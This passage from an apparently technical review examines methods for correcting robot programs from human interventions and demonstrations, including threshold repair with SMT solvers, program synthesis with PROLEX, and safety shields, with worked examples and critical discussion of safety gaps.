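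Eiband and colleagues tested this with 21 people from the German Aerospace Center, all with technical backgrounds. Each person taught two tasks in three ways. In the proposed method, the robot stopped when it detected an anomaly. In a manual version, the user decided when to stop the robot and add an action. In the third, the user demonstrated all the variants in advance.

Automatic detection led to significantly more successful programs than the manual version in both tasks. In one task, it also did better than teaching everything in advance, although Eiband and colleagues contradict themselves about which one.

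The manual version failed mainly because people used information that the robot did not have. In one task, an aluminium block was sometimes turned by 90 degrees. Thirteen people stopped the robot and demonstrated the new action before the gripper had closed on the block. They could see that the block was turned, but the robot could detect this only from how far its gripper closed. At that decision point, the readings were the same for both orientations, so the robot could not tell which action to choose. In the other task, 16 people made the same kind of mistake, even though the experimenters had told everyone that the robot could not see.

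This kind of error is hard to find by reading the graph, because a decision point placed too early looks like one in the right place. Participants also did not get a reliable impression from teaching alone. Five of them lowered their ratings of the manual version and of teaching in advance, but not of automatic detection, after seeing how the robot had carried out their programs.

### Turning a correction into a named preference

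People also interrupt a robot that is completing its task when they dislike how it does so, for example if it carries a knife with the blade pointing at them. Stopping the robot shows that something is wrong but not what. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns a feature that explains the interruption and uses it to adjust its policy.

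*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper on the same project, describes an early design. In a pilot with 13 people, the reasons for interrupting the robot were an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects, and the robot's speed. A neural network would learn to predict which of these features applied from the timing of the interruption and the movements of the robot and the objects. The robot would then state its guess, for instance by asking whether the user wants it to change the knife's orientation. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, would receive the feature as an extra input.

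A user can easily judge whether "knife orientation" is the right explanation but can't trace how the second network uses it, so the policy itself isn't readable. The design also assumes that two people who interrupt in the same situation have the same reason, which seems doubtful because one may dislike the speed and another the position. Many people in the pilot also interrupted too late, after the robot had already failed beyond repair, for example by sweeping all the pretend broken glass onto the floor.

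In the 2025 evaluation, 48 participants each used one version of the system for household tasks. Adding features improved the robot's measured performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust, compared with a version without them. The performance result is more informative than the ratings, since people might trust a robot more simply because it appears to respond to them. To test for this, the 2024 plan included a group whose robot would deliberately name and use the wrong feature.

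### Whether a correction breaks what already worked

After each change, ILBERT adjusts the ranges of neighbouring actions so that the end of one still fits the start of the next. Scherf and colleagues do not report testing the revised tree on the original demonstrations or on earlier successful runs. A wider pre-condition still includes every case it did before, but a wider post-condition can cause more trouble, because the tree skips any action whose effect seems to hold already. If a user wrongly confirms a failed grasp, the software may treat a half-open gripper as a finished grasp and skip the grasp next time.

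The answers on the tablet can only widen ranges, which would be dangerous if a range kept the robot away from people. Suppose "carry part" requires a distance of at least 1.0 m and the robot stops because someone is standing at 0.8 m. If the user correctly confirms that carrying the part is the next action, the software would apply the same rule and lower the limit to 0.72 m. None of the six distances in the experiments involved a bystander, but a system that used the distance to a bystander would need a way to lock that range.

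In the task graph, the robot repeats a newly demonstrated action once, which tests the correction in the situation that prompted it. The old action stays the same, but the robot now has to choose it correctly at the new decision point. Automatic detection helps because the software adds the point only after the readings have differed measurably. Refining an action is riskier because, as Eiband and colleagues note, it makes the force alarm less sensitive in later runs. This is intended when boxes vary in weight, but the robot may then also fail to stop when it pushes against someone's arm.

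CoBT doesn't compare a tree from a new demonstration with the previous tree. In the 2024 design by Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, the robot retries the task after a correction so the user can see whether the correction helped, but the robot doesn't repeat tasks the user had already accepted.

ILBERT could easily replay its recordings through the revised tree, as with the misplaced "stop" branch, because every frame in the original demonstrations already has an action label. Solver-based repair goes further by fitting several corrections at once. Replaying the recordings would catch a grasp that the tree now skips, but not a new danger in a situation that nobody recorded.

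## Repairing a state machine from a few corrections

ILBERT widens a range each time the user answers a question on the tablet. But a robot's move from one action to the next often depends on several thresholds, and corrections can require conflicting changes to them. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, present SRTR, a method that fits the thresholds to all the corrections at once. They extended it in *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020).

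The main example is a soccer robot, and the user is a roboticist. A state machine switches the robot between actions such as going to the ball, intercepting it and kicking it. The conditions for these transitions contain thresholds, such as the greatest distance at which the robot should try to kick. The right values depend on the friction of the carpet and the mass of the ball, so a robot that plays well in the simulator may play badly on a real field. When the robot fails to kick, a roboticist who is watching can easily tell that it should have, but it is harder to work out which of about a dozen thresholds to change and by how much.

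### From a log to constraints

While the robot plays, SRTR records the sensor readings, the program's variables and the current state at every time step. The roboticist later replays the log, stops where the robot did the wrong thing and picks the state it should have moved to. SRTR takes the code that chooses the next state and fills in the recorded values, which leaves a condition whose only unknowns are the thresholds.

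In the paper's worked example, the robot kept moving towards the ball when it should have kicked. Four tests have to pass before it kicks, and one failed. That test requires the ball's sideways distance to be less than half the maximum kicking distance, but the sideways distance was 40 and the maximum was 80. SRTR raised the maximum to 80.5, although any value above 80 would have worked.

SRTR finds the new values with a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Such a solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, or establishes that there are none. "Modulo theories" means that the formula can contain statements from areas of mathematics such as arithmetic. For example, *x* = 4 and *y* = 5 satisfy "*x* > 3, and either *x* < 2 or *y* > *x*". In the MaxSMT version of the problem, the solver may leave some constraints unsatisfied but pays a penalty for each one. SRTR uses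 this version because corrections can contradict each other. The solver minimises

Σ *wᵢ* + Σ |*δⱼ*|

where *δⱼ* is the change to threshold *j* and *wᵢ* is the penalty for correction *i*. The penalty is 0 if the new thresholds give the state the roboticist asked for, and *H* if they don't. A large *H* favours satisfying corrections, and a small *H* favours leaving the thresholds alone.

### Three corrections worked by hand

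Suppose a robot kicks when the ball is at most 80 mm away and its aim is off by at most 10°. The roboticist marks three moments in the log.

| Correction | Ball distance | Aim error | What the robot did | What it should have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 mm | 6° | approached | kicked |
| Second | 70 mm | 12° | approached | kicked |
| Third | 76 mm | 8° | kicked | approached |

The first correction needs a distance threshold of at least 84 mm, and the second needs an angle threshold of at least 12°. With both changes, the robot also kicks at 76 mm and 8°, which the third correction forbids, so at most two of the three corrections can be satisfied. The next table gives the total cost of the main options for three values of *H*.

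| New thresholds | Corrections satisfied | *H* = 1 | *H* = 3 | *H* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mm, 10° (no change) | none | **3** | 9 | 60 |
| 80 mm, 12° | second | 4 | **8** | 42 |
| 84 mm, 12° | first, second | 7 | 9 | **26** |
| 84 mm, 7° | first, third | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| 75 mm, 12° | second, third | 8 | 10 | 27 |

With *H* at 20, the solver keeps the first two corrections and drops the third, but only by a margin of one. It has no information about which correction was a mistake, so it keeps the pair with the lowest objective value. If the third moment had been at 79 mm, a distance threshold of 78 mm would satisfy the second and third corrections with an objective value of 24, and the solver would drop the first. The robot would then wait until the ball was closer because of one mistake by the roboticist.

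The sum also adds millimetres to degrees. If the programmer had stored the distance in centimetres, the first two corrections together would come to 5.4 with *H* at 3, and the solver would choose them over the second correction alone. Someone setting *H* therefore needs to know the units of every threshold.

The repaired robot will also kick when the ball is 84 mm away and its aim is off by 12°. The roboticist approved each value separately but never approved this combination.

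The extended version lets the roboticist set a higher penalty for breaking more important corrections, or ask for several alternative repairs. Each new alternative must satisfy a correction that an earlier one broke, and break one that the earlier one satisfied. In a test with ten partly conflicting corrections, the soccer robot's success rate started at about 30%. Two of the three alternatives raised it to roughly 85%. The third raised it to 80%, but favoured shots from near the goal.

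### Success before and after repair

Holtz and colleagues tested SRTR on four simulated behaviours: an attacker that tries to score, a deflector that redirects a moving ball with one touch, a wheeled robot that docks at its charging station, and a car that overtakes slower traffic. They started each behaviour with poor thresholds, then compared SRTR with a domain expert who had the code, the simulator and 30 minutes to adjust the thresholds by hand.

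| Behaviour | Thresholds | Corrections | Success before | After the expert | After SRTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflector | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docker | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtaking car | 5 | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Each figure comes from at least 5,000 test situations, so the repairs worked beyond the two or three marked moments. The comparison with the expert is weaker because it involved only one person, working under a short time limit. For the car, a run counts as a success only if it passes every slower vehicle without coming too close to any other. About one run in seven still failed after the repair, and the success rate doesn't show how many of those failed to pass a slower vehicle and how many came too close to another.

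In the 2018 experiments, the attacker needed 23 randomly chosen corrections to reach a peak success rate of 87%. A single informative correction could raise the rate sharply, while others had almost no effect. A roboticist who recognises the informative moments therefore improves the robot much more with each correction than one who marks failures at random.

SRTR adjusted six thresholds in 10 milliseconds. Trying all combinations on a coarse grid took 1,300 hours of processor time and gave the same success rate of 89%. With 40 corrections, the solver Z3 still needed less than 0.04 seconds. Z3 can't adjust thresholds inside trigonometric functions, such as the sine of a viewing angle, so SRTR leaves those at their old values. Another solver, dReal, can adjust them, but it doesn't support MaxSMT and took about 250 seconds on average for 40 corrections.

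On a real robot, the attacker with its simulator thresholds scored in about 25% of 90 trials. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more raised it to about 86%. An attacker the group had tuned extensively for RoboCup 2017 scored in about 76%. It has extra states for special cases that never came up in the trials, so the test favoured the simpler attacker. The first three corrections also came from logs of the same 18 starting positions used in the trials. The evidence that repairs carry over to new positions comes from the simulator.

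### When the robot acts too early

A missed kick is easy to correct because the log contains the moment when the robot should have kicked. A kick that comes too early is harder to correct because the log doesn't contain that moment. The roboticist can only mark the kick as wrong, and the smallest repair may delay it by a single time step.

The extended version adds a "continue correction", as Holtz and colleagues call it. A simulator takes over from the marked moment and keeps the robot from kicking until the roboticist says it should kick. Each step before that adds a constraint against kicking, and the last step adds a constraint in favour of it.

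| Repair of an attacker that sometimes kicks too early | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No repair | 78.5% |
| One "do not kick" correction | 78.6% |
| One continue correction | 78.3% |
| Continue correction, limited to one part of the condition | 82.4% |
| Continue correction plus 20 examples of good kicks | 82.6% |

The continue correction changed the robot's behaviour much more than the single "do not kick", but it improved the behaviour in some positions and worsened it in others. Adding the 20 good kicks introduced a penalty for changing what already worked. ILBERT and the other interactive methods lack this check, and here the repair helped only when it was included. Even so, the penalty for losing a good kick is the same as for violating any other correction, so the solver can still return a repair that loses one.

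### What new thresholds can't fix

SRTR assumes that the state machine already has the right states and conditions. Suppose the soccer robot kicks the ball into a teammate because its kicking condition doesn't check for teammates. If the roboticist marks the kick as wrong, the solver can satisfy the correction only by tightening the distance or angle threshold, and the robot then stops making good kicks from the same position. If the roboticist also supplies a good kick with the same readings, no thresholds can satisfy both examples.

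SRTR also does not protect safety rules that aren't stated in the corrections. In the earlier factory example, the robot stops carrying a part when a person comes closer than 2.0 m. If it stops for someone at 1.6 m and the roboticist marks this as a mistake, SRTR can lower the limit to 1.6 m for a penalty of only 0.4, because its objective treats a change to a safety distance the same as a change to a kicking distance.

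The extended version lets the roboticist list which thresholds the solver may change, so they could leave the safety distance off the list. But changing another threshold could still make the robot behave unsafely. Suppose the robot uses a threshold on how far its gripper has closed to infer whether it is holding a part. If a repair changed that threshold, the robot could treat a full gripper as empty and keep moving until the person was only 1.0 m away.

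A later program by the same researchers can find missing conditions if the robot senses the relevant fact. *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) describes LDIPS, which starts from demonstrations of when to switch between actions. It builds candidate expressions from the recorded quantities, such as the distance between robot and ball, and uses an SMT solver to find thresholds that fit the demonstrations. If no thresholds fit, it tries another expression. LDIPS also tracks units, so it never compares a distance with a speed. Tracking units and removing duplicates cut the number of candidates for the attacker from 14,184 to 175.

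The attacker that LDIPS learned scored in 87% of simulated trials but only 50% on the real robot. After Holtz and colleagues adjusted its thresholds with a method like SRTR, using ten real runs, it scored in 64%. The same method improved a hand-written attacker from 42% to 70%. A neural network trained for the same job had needed about a thousand times as many examples as LDIPS, and ten runs had almost no effect on it. These results show that named thresholds are easy to readjust, but the repair changed only thresholds, so it didn't test whether LDIPS can add a condition after a failure.

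### Adding an action to the state machine

*Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez, Short and colleagues, 2018) proposes State-Indexed Task Updates (SITU), which can add a whole action. For example, a robot that has learned to pour from a pitcher might fail because the pitcher now has a lid. The person guides the robot's arm through the missing part of the task, and the software cuts this corrective demonstration into segments.

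Each state in the task model contains a movement and a classifier that estimates whether the movement can start in the current situation. SITU compares each segment only with the movements that could start there. If one matches, SITU retrains that movement with the new data. Otherwise, it adds a new state and links it to the previous one. It also merges movements that have become too similar.

SITU can therefore make a change that SRTR can't, without rebuilding the whole model, but it has no step that checks the rest of the task afterwards. The repaired state machine is also less readable. A person can see the new state, but the condition for entering it is a statistical classifier rather than a named distance. Gutierrez and colleagues planned to compare corrections with teaching from scratch, using people who had never taught a robot, but their paper contains no results.

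### Learning thresholds from taps on a button

SRTR needs a roboticist who can read a log. In *Iterative Repair of Social Robot Programs from Implicit User Feedback*, Chung and Cakmak instead get corrections from the person using the robot. A programmer writes the state machine but leaves uncertain thresholds blank, giving a range of likely values for each. The robot then leads the user through an activity, such as neck exercises or a series of questions. The user taps "Go back" if the robot moves on too soon and "Next" if it fails to move on.

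The software uses these taps to correct the log. After "Go back", it relabels the time since the wrong move with the earlier state. After "Next", it relabels a fixed period before the tap with the later state. It then applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of a set of thresholds ∝ old probability × overlap

The overlap is the share of the corrected log in which a robot with those thresholds would have been in the right state. For example, the robot might wait one, two or three seconds after an answer, with all three equally likely at first. If the overlaps are 50%, 90% and 60%, the probabilities become 25%, 45% and 30%. If the overlaps in the next session are 40%, 80% and 80%, the probabilities become about 14%, 51% and 34%, so the robot waits two seconds.

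SRTR looks for the smallest change that satisfies the corrections at the marked moments. Here, evidence from every earlier session stays in the probabilities, which reduces the effect of one bad session but slows adaptation. In a quiet room, one user needed five taps in the first session and none in the next two. In a noisy open area, the same user needed five taps in the first session, three in the second and two in the third.

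Ten people used the robot for two tasks, with four sessions of each. The average number of taps fell from 6 to 0.25 for the neck exercises and from 5 to 2.88 for the questions. Some improvement was almost certain because the robot's initial settings never let it move on without a tap, but by the end the neck exercises needed almost no taps.

The questions went worse partly because some people didn't tap "Go back" when the robot skipped ahead. The software treated these unmarked mistakes as correct behaviour and chose thresholds that made the robot worse. One participant complained that the robot had become very quick to skip questions while they were still talking. In SRTR, unmarked moments have no effect, so overlooking a fault doesn't reinforce it, but good behaviour is also unprotected unless somebody marks it.

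### Repairs by language models and verifiers

More recent methods also try to change the structure. Gan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Help Developers with Robotic Finite State Machine Modification?*, built ChatFSM, which uses a language model to edit a state machine's code from a written request. They took their test cases from nine years of code by a university team that builds household robots. Of the 87 code changes they reviewed, only six added, removed or altered states, transitions or conditions. This partly supports SRTR's assumption that the structure is usually right, although the other 81 include changes such as renaming, and it is unclear how many adjusted thresholds.

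Gan and colleagues report that ChatFSM reproduced the developers' changes. But a language model had written the requests for those changes by comparing the old and new code, so the requests could name the exact states to add or remove. Someone who has just watched a robot fail would rarely be that precise. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) does not need such requests, because its language model rewrites a state machine of plain-language triggers and actions using the day's video and any feedback from the person. The model is instructed to write the version that helps the person most, whereas SRTR's objective also penalizes every change.

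Other systems check a proposed repair before the robot uses it:

- *INPROVF* (2025) asks a language model for new robot skills when the world breaks an assumption behind the controller, then tests formally whether the task is achievable with them.
- *OopsieRecover* (2026) turns a person's corrective movement and description into a rule for a neural policy, then checks whether the rule explains every correction of the same type.
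- *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) takes its corrections from a program that searches for unsafe behaviour, so a person doesn't have to notice each fault first.

The last of these comes closest to protecting a rule that no user has mentioned, but somebody still has to state the rule.

A repair can also pass its checks and leave the fault in place. *RoboDx* (2026) tested AI agents on robot software with inserted faults. On 35 of 94 tasks, the faulty program passed the ordinary unit tests before any repair. On tasks with two faults, the repairs by Anthropic's model Opus that passed verification left 32 inserted faults in the code. Some of these may be harmless in the situations tested but could affect the robot in others.

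## Writing a program from demonstrations of long tasks

SRTR adjusts thresholds in an existing state machine, but for some chores, writing the structure is the hard part. To collect the dirty sheets from every room in a hotel, for example, a robot has to repeat its actions for each room, bed and sheet, and leave the clean sheets where they are. In *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks (Extended Version)*, Patton, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) present PROLEX, which can write a program with these loops and conditions from a single demonstration.

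Each demonstration consists of the initial state of the rooms and a trace, which lists the person's high-level actions in order. The initial state includes the objects, their properties (such as "dirty") and their relations (such as "on top of"). A program is consistent with the demonstration if running it from the same initial state produces exactly the same trace.

### From traces to a sketch

In an invented example, a café worker demonstrates how to clear and wipe tables in two rooms. The robot already has the actions "clear table" and "wipe table".

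| Room | Table | State at the start | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | dirty, free | cleared and wiped it |
| 1 | B | clean, occupied | left it alone |
| 1 | C | dirty, free | cleared and wiped it |
| 2 | D | clean, occupied | left it alone |
| 2 | E | dirty, free | cleared and wiped it |

PROLEX replaces each object with its type and each action with a symbol. With G for "go to room", C for "clear table" and W for "wipe table", the two traces become GCWCW and GCW. PROLEX then looks for regular expressions that match both. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and two candidates here are:

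- G(CW)\*, where the star means that "clear, wipe" repeats any number of times.
- G((CW)?)\*, where the question mark means that any repetition of "clear, wipe" may be missing.

PROLEX turns each pattern into a sketch, which is a program with gaps. A star becomes a loop, and a question mark becomes a condition. G(CW)\* becomes "for each table, clear it and wipe it". G((CW)?)\* becomes "for each table, if [gap], clear it and wipe it".

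PROLEX tries simpler patterns first. A program without a condition would clear all three tables in room 1, but the worker cleared only two. PROLEX can reject this sketch by counting how many times the loop would run, without trying ways to fill any remaining gaps. Patton and colleagues prove that this check never rejects a sketch that could still lead to a program consistent with the demonstrations.

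The sketch with the condition passes the check, and one way of filling its gap gives this program:

```
go to the room
for each table in the room:
    if the table is free:
        clear the table
        wipe the table
```

The traces don't record the worker looking around the room, so PROLEX adds commands that make the robot look for objects before it uses them.

### How a language model guides the search

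In the hotel example, the finished program picks up a sheet if it is dirty and on top of a bed. The trace contains no action on a bed and no mention of dirt, so PROLEX has to find both conditions among everything in the room descriptions. One of the simulated homes in the tests contained 1,109 objects.

PROLEX chooses what to try first by turning the unfinished program into English with a blank in it and using BERT, a small language model, to rank the permitted words. When the blank was the type of object to check for sheets, BERT gave "bed" a probability of 80%, "chair" 10% and "mug" 5%. When the blank was the sheet's property, it gave "dirty" 75% and "folded" 20%.

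These probabilities only set the order of the search, and every finished program still has to reproduce the traces. But PROLEX stops at the first program that does. If several programs would, BERT's ranking can determine which one the user gets, and the user doesn't learn that there were others.

### Other programs that fit the same traces

In the café, every table the worker cleared was dirty and free, and every table the worker left alone was clean and occupied. Replacing "free" with "dirty" in the program therefore gives the same traces. So does combining the two properties with "and" or "or", which PROLEX's language allows. The four programs behave differently in a new room with a dirty, occupied table and a clean, free one.

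| Condition in the program | Dirty, occupied table | Clean, free table |
|---|---|---|
| Free | leaves it alone | clears and wipes it |
| Dirty | clears and wipes it | leaves it alone |
| Dirty and free | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Dirty or free | clears and wipes it | clears and wipes it |

If the worker meant the robot to wait until the guests have gone, "dirty" and "dirty or free" are both wrong, because a robot with either condition would reach in front of people who are still eating. BERT might well rank "dirty" above "free", because "dirty" is more common in sentences about wiping tables.

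Replaying the recordings can't catch this mistake, because PROLEX accepts only programs that reproduce them, so all four programs pass. Replay would have caught the misplaced "stop" branch in the factory example. Here, someone has to read the program or add a demonstration that not all four programs can reproduce.

This program takes seconds to read, but the reader has to notice that a condition is missing. "If the table is dirty, clear it and wipe it" would have the robot clear a guest's half-finished meal, but it sounds right to a reader who doesn't think of that case. A single demonstration in the new room would settle the matter if the worker left the occupied table alone and cleared the free one, because only "free" would still fit as the condition. Leaving a table alone counts as evidence because a program that clears it would produce actions that aren't in the demonstration.

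However, the worker has to know to demonstrate in this room, and people in the ILBERT pilot study often varied the wrong things. The room description also has to include whether a table is occupied. If it doesn't, and the worker gives a new demonstration by clearing one dirty table and leaving another, PROLEX may find only an accidental difference between them, such as which one is near the window.

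### How often PROLEX found the intended program

Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 40 household tasks, 25 from an existing collection of simulated activities and 15 from a survey of students. They ran each task in three simulated homes, for 120 tests in total, with one demonstration and a limit of 120 seconds per test. In the table, a program is "finished" if PROLEX found it within the limit and "as intended" if it was also equivalent to a program written by hand for the task.

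| Home | Objects | Average length of demonstration | Finished | As intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 11 actions | 35 of 40 | 25 |
| Medium | 295 | 13 actions | 35 of 40 | 29 |
| Hard | 1,109 | 24 actions | 29 of 40 | 24 |

Patton and colleagues report that PROLEX finished 80% of the tests and that 81% of the finished programs were as intended. Adding up the results for individual tasks, as the table does, gives 83% and 79%. Either way, about 65% of all tests ended with the intended program. Larger homes made the search slower but wrong programs less likely, because a wrong condition rarely picks out exactly the right objects among so many.

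Finished programs were right much less often when the task involved a condition, which the overall figures don't show. Of the programs meant to have no condition, 61 of 65 were right, compared with only 17 of the 34 meant to have at least one. This matters for safety because a condition often specifies when the robot should not act.

One survey task was to open the kitchen window if the stove is on. PROLEX finished within three seconds in every home but never found the intended program. Patton and colleagues explain that PROLEX can learn a condition only if the demonstration includes some objects that meet it and some that don't. If the stove is on in the only recording, "open the kitchen window" fits as well as the conditional program and is simpler. Similarly, if a home has only one object of a certain type, PROLEX may write a command for that object instead of a loop over all objects of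 that type.

When PROLEX ran out of time, it was usually because BERT's prediction of which type of object to look for was wrong. Still, PROLEX lost only 8% of the tasks without BERT, compared with about 19% without the check for sketches that could not work. Without the sketches themselves, it solved no tasks. In the easy home, PROLEX finished 88% of the tasks, while the general-purpose solver CVC5 finished 25% even when given the correct sketches.

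Patton and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to write the programs directly. It solved no tasks when given the full description of the home. When given only the demonstration, it solved 25% of tasks overall but 11% of those with conditions. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The missing information is a more lasting problem, because a better model can guess the intended condition more often but can't find it in a recording that doesn't show it.

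These tests were also easier for PROLEX than real use would be. Patton and colleagues produced the demonstrations by running the intended programs, so the traces contained no slips or detours. Because a program has to match the trace exactly, a person who wiped one table twice could rule out the program they had in mind. The descriptions of the homes were complete and correct, and the tests did not involve a physical robot or people reading the finished programs.

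### Asking which program the person meant

PROLEX could instead keep searching after the first consistent program and ask the user to choose between the candidates. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a tool that does this for programs that edit images, search for images or transform data. Socrates describes a situation where the candidates behave differently and offers up to four possible outcomes as answers. Each candidate must match exactly one answer, so the user's choice rules out every candidate that matches a different one.

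Socrates looks for questions that are short and that remove many candidates whatever the user answers. Barnaby and colleagues define a question's disambiguation power as

1 − (largest number of candidates that any one answer would leave ÷ number of candidates).

In the café example, suppose the software asks which tables the robot should clear if one is dirty and occupied and another is clean and free. The possible answers are the first, the second, both or neither. Each answer leaves one of the four programs, so the disambiguation power is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A question about only the dirty, occupied table would leave two programs either way, so its power would be 50%.

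The question also describes a case that someone reading the program might not think of. In the tests, Socrates always found the intended program, while earlier methods that ask users to label examples failed on up to 36% of the tasks. People also answered its questions 38% more accurately. This is strong evidence for asking about behaviour, although none of the tasks involved a robot. The method also works only if the candidates include the intended program; if no candidate checks for guests, Socrates won't ask about them.

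A robot may also misread its camera images. If it mistakes a dirty table for a clean one, comparing each program's result exactly with the user's example could rule out the right program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) instead considers a set of possible readings and keeps a program if at least one of its possible results matches the example. This leaves more programs, so the method has the user keep labeling inputs until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

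Other systems ask for further demonstrations. A feature of the task may vary across demonstrations because the person doesn't care about it or because they weren't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes software that estimates which features the person probably overlooked, then asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In the café, it might ask the worker to think about whether guests are sitting at the table. The method learns a reward, which is a score for the robot's behaviour, rather than a readable program, but the same request would also help in learning a program.

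*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has people compare pairs of robot movements that differ in an overlooked feature, such as how close the arm comes to a person. It showed the movements in simulation because some would be unsafe on a real robot. Filtering out the unsafe ones would have left people with only acceptable behaviour to judge. To learn whether it may clear an occupied table, a robot should likewise ask with a picture or a description rather than by trying it.

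People can also state the condition while they demonstrate. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 non-programmers taught soccer tactics to virtual players through a mixed-reality headset. A participant might show a pass and say that it applies only when the defender comes towards them. A vision-language model turns the recording and the words into a program. The system shows the program as a diagram of decisions and acts it out with its own narration. The user corrects the program with another narrated demonstration.

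The participants were able to refine the programs to match what they meant, and found the system easy to use. If the café worker said "the guests have left, so I can clear this table," that would supply the information missing from the two traces. But people don't mention everything they take for granted, and a worker who would never reach across a guest's plate may not think to say so.

More recent systems give the whole job to a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests code. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the agent can ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the task when it judges that this would help. It asks mainly to work out how to handle objects, so the guidance may not reveal a misunderstanding about when to act. *RAPID* (2026) tests each piece of a program on the demonstrated scene and on variations of it, which can expose code that works only in the original scene. However,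 the agent also infers the test for success from the demonstration. If it concludes that the goal is to have no dirty tables, a program that clears tables in front of seated guests will pass in every variation. A later section covers how such programs are checked.

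## Non-experts repairing a kitchen robot, and the effect of wrong repairs

A robot that has learned its task well can still fail in a new kitchen, for example because the sliced tomatoes have run out or a carpet covers part of the floor. *Correct Me If I'm Wrong* (van Waveren, Pek et al., 2022) tested whether people without technical training could repair such failures in a simulated kitchen robot.

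The robot learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually favours the actions that lead to the highest total. Its policy is a table of scores, one for each action in each situation, from which a reader can learn very little. When an action fails, the robot shows people a picture of the kitchen and a list of its actions so far, and asks how to avoid the failure in future. Their answer becomes a shield, a readable component that checks each action the policy chooses and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated rule.

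Earlier researchers had mostly used shields to enforce safety, but here the shield repairs a task. The method assumes that the robot detects its own failures, so a robot that spilled coffee without detecting it would never ask for help.

### Three rules for a shield

Let *δ*(*s*, *a*) be the situation that follows when the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *D* be the set of desired situations, those without the failure. The first rule refines an action:

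refine(*s*, *a*) = *a* if *δ*(*s*, *a*) is in *D*, and *c*(*s*, *a*) if it is not

Here *c*(*s*, *a*) is the replacement the person suggested. If "fetch tomato slice" would fail because there are no slices, the shield replaces it with "fetch tomato" and "chop tomato". If there are slices, the shield does nothing.

The second rule substitutes an item. The robot intends to use the original item *p*, and the person has named an alternative *q*:

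alt(*a* with *p*) = *a* with *p* if *p* is in the kitchen, and *a* with *q* if it is not

The third rule forbids actions. From the full set of actions *A*, it leaves only

allowed(*s*) = {*a* in *A* : *δ*(*s*, *a*) is in *D*}

so a robot standing next to a carpeted tile can no longer choose to move onto it.

The first and third rules check one action ahead. This is enough for a simulated robot that moves one tile at a time and can stop on any tile. A real arm swinging towards a person may need to brake several steps before the collision, when its next position still looks harmless.

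With the shield in place, the robot trains again. At each step it picks an allowed action, the shield refines that action or swaps the item if necessary, and the robot carries out the result and updates its scores. Retraining lets the robot adjust the rest of its plan, for example by finding a new route once a tile is forbidden. Each step carries a penalty of 0.04, which encourages short solutions. A replacement is penalized as one step even if it contains several actions, so the robot receives a smaller penalty for triggering the shield than for choosing the same actions itself.

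### What 28 people understood and suggested

The participants came from a crowdsourcing website and had little or no programming experience. Each saw three failures: a salad with no sliced tomato available, a cake with no wheat flour, and a coffee delivery that ended on a carpet where the robot got stuck. For each one, they explained in writing why the robot had failed and gave a general rule for avoiding the problem. They then tried to build the rule from programming blocks.

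| Task | Understood the failure | Gave a usable repair in words |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

On average, 77% of people understood the failure. Van Waveren and colleagues report an average of 67% for usable repairs, although the three figures in the table average 64%. The gap between understanding and repair was widest for the coffee. Several people saw that the carpet had stopped the robot but couldn't turn this into a working rule.

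Even people whose written answer was right struggled to express it in blocks. *Exploring Non-Expert Robot Programming Through Crowdsourcing* (van Waveren, Carter and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with 279 people, found that non-experts could build simple programs, such as one that makes a cat move if it blocks the robot's way, after at most a minute and a half of instruction. They had trouble with loops, variables and placing blocks. A little more practice might therefore help people use blocks.

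Words are easier for the person, but someone or something has to translate them into a shield. van Waveren (2022), in *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures*, explains that the instructions encouraged people to use "always", "never" and "if … then", which correspond to operators in temporal logic. A sensible answer can still be too vague. "Use an alternative flour", for example, doesn't name the item that the second rule needs.

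### Retraining with correct repairs

The next table compares retraining with and without a shield made from a correct answer. An episode is one attempt at the task.

| Task | Correct repair | With the shield | Without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Fetch a whole tomato and chop it | Learned about 30% faster, with fewer bad outcomes | Learned more slowly |
| Cake | Use almond flour | Learned after 104 episodes on average | Not reliably learned after 500 episodes |
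| Coffee | Never move onto carpet | Learned after 24 episodes on average | Not learned |

For the coffee task, an engineer could also train the robot without a shield by adding a penalty for stepping on carpet. This took 25% more episodes, and the robot behaved worse during training.

A correct repair clearly helped in these kitchens, which were grids of nine and 20 tiles. How much it helped is less certain, because van Waveren and colleagues allowed little random exploration during retraining. A robot that rarely tries anything new will keep reaching for the missing flour, so more exploration might have reduced the advantage. They chose this setting because exploration is expensive on a real robot, but they had not yet tested the method on one.

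### Three wrong repairs

Most of the wrong answers could not do damage, because only one per task used actions the robot could perform. Van Waveren and colleagues turned each of those answers into a shield.

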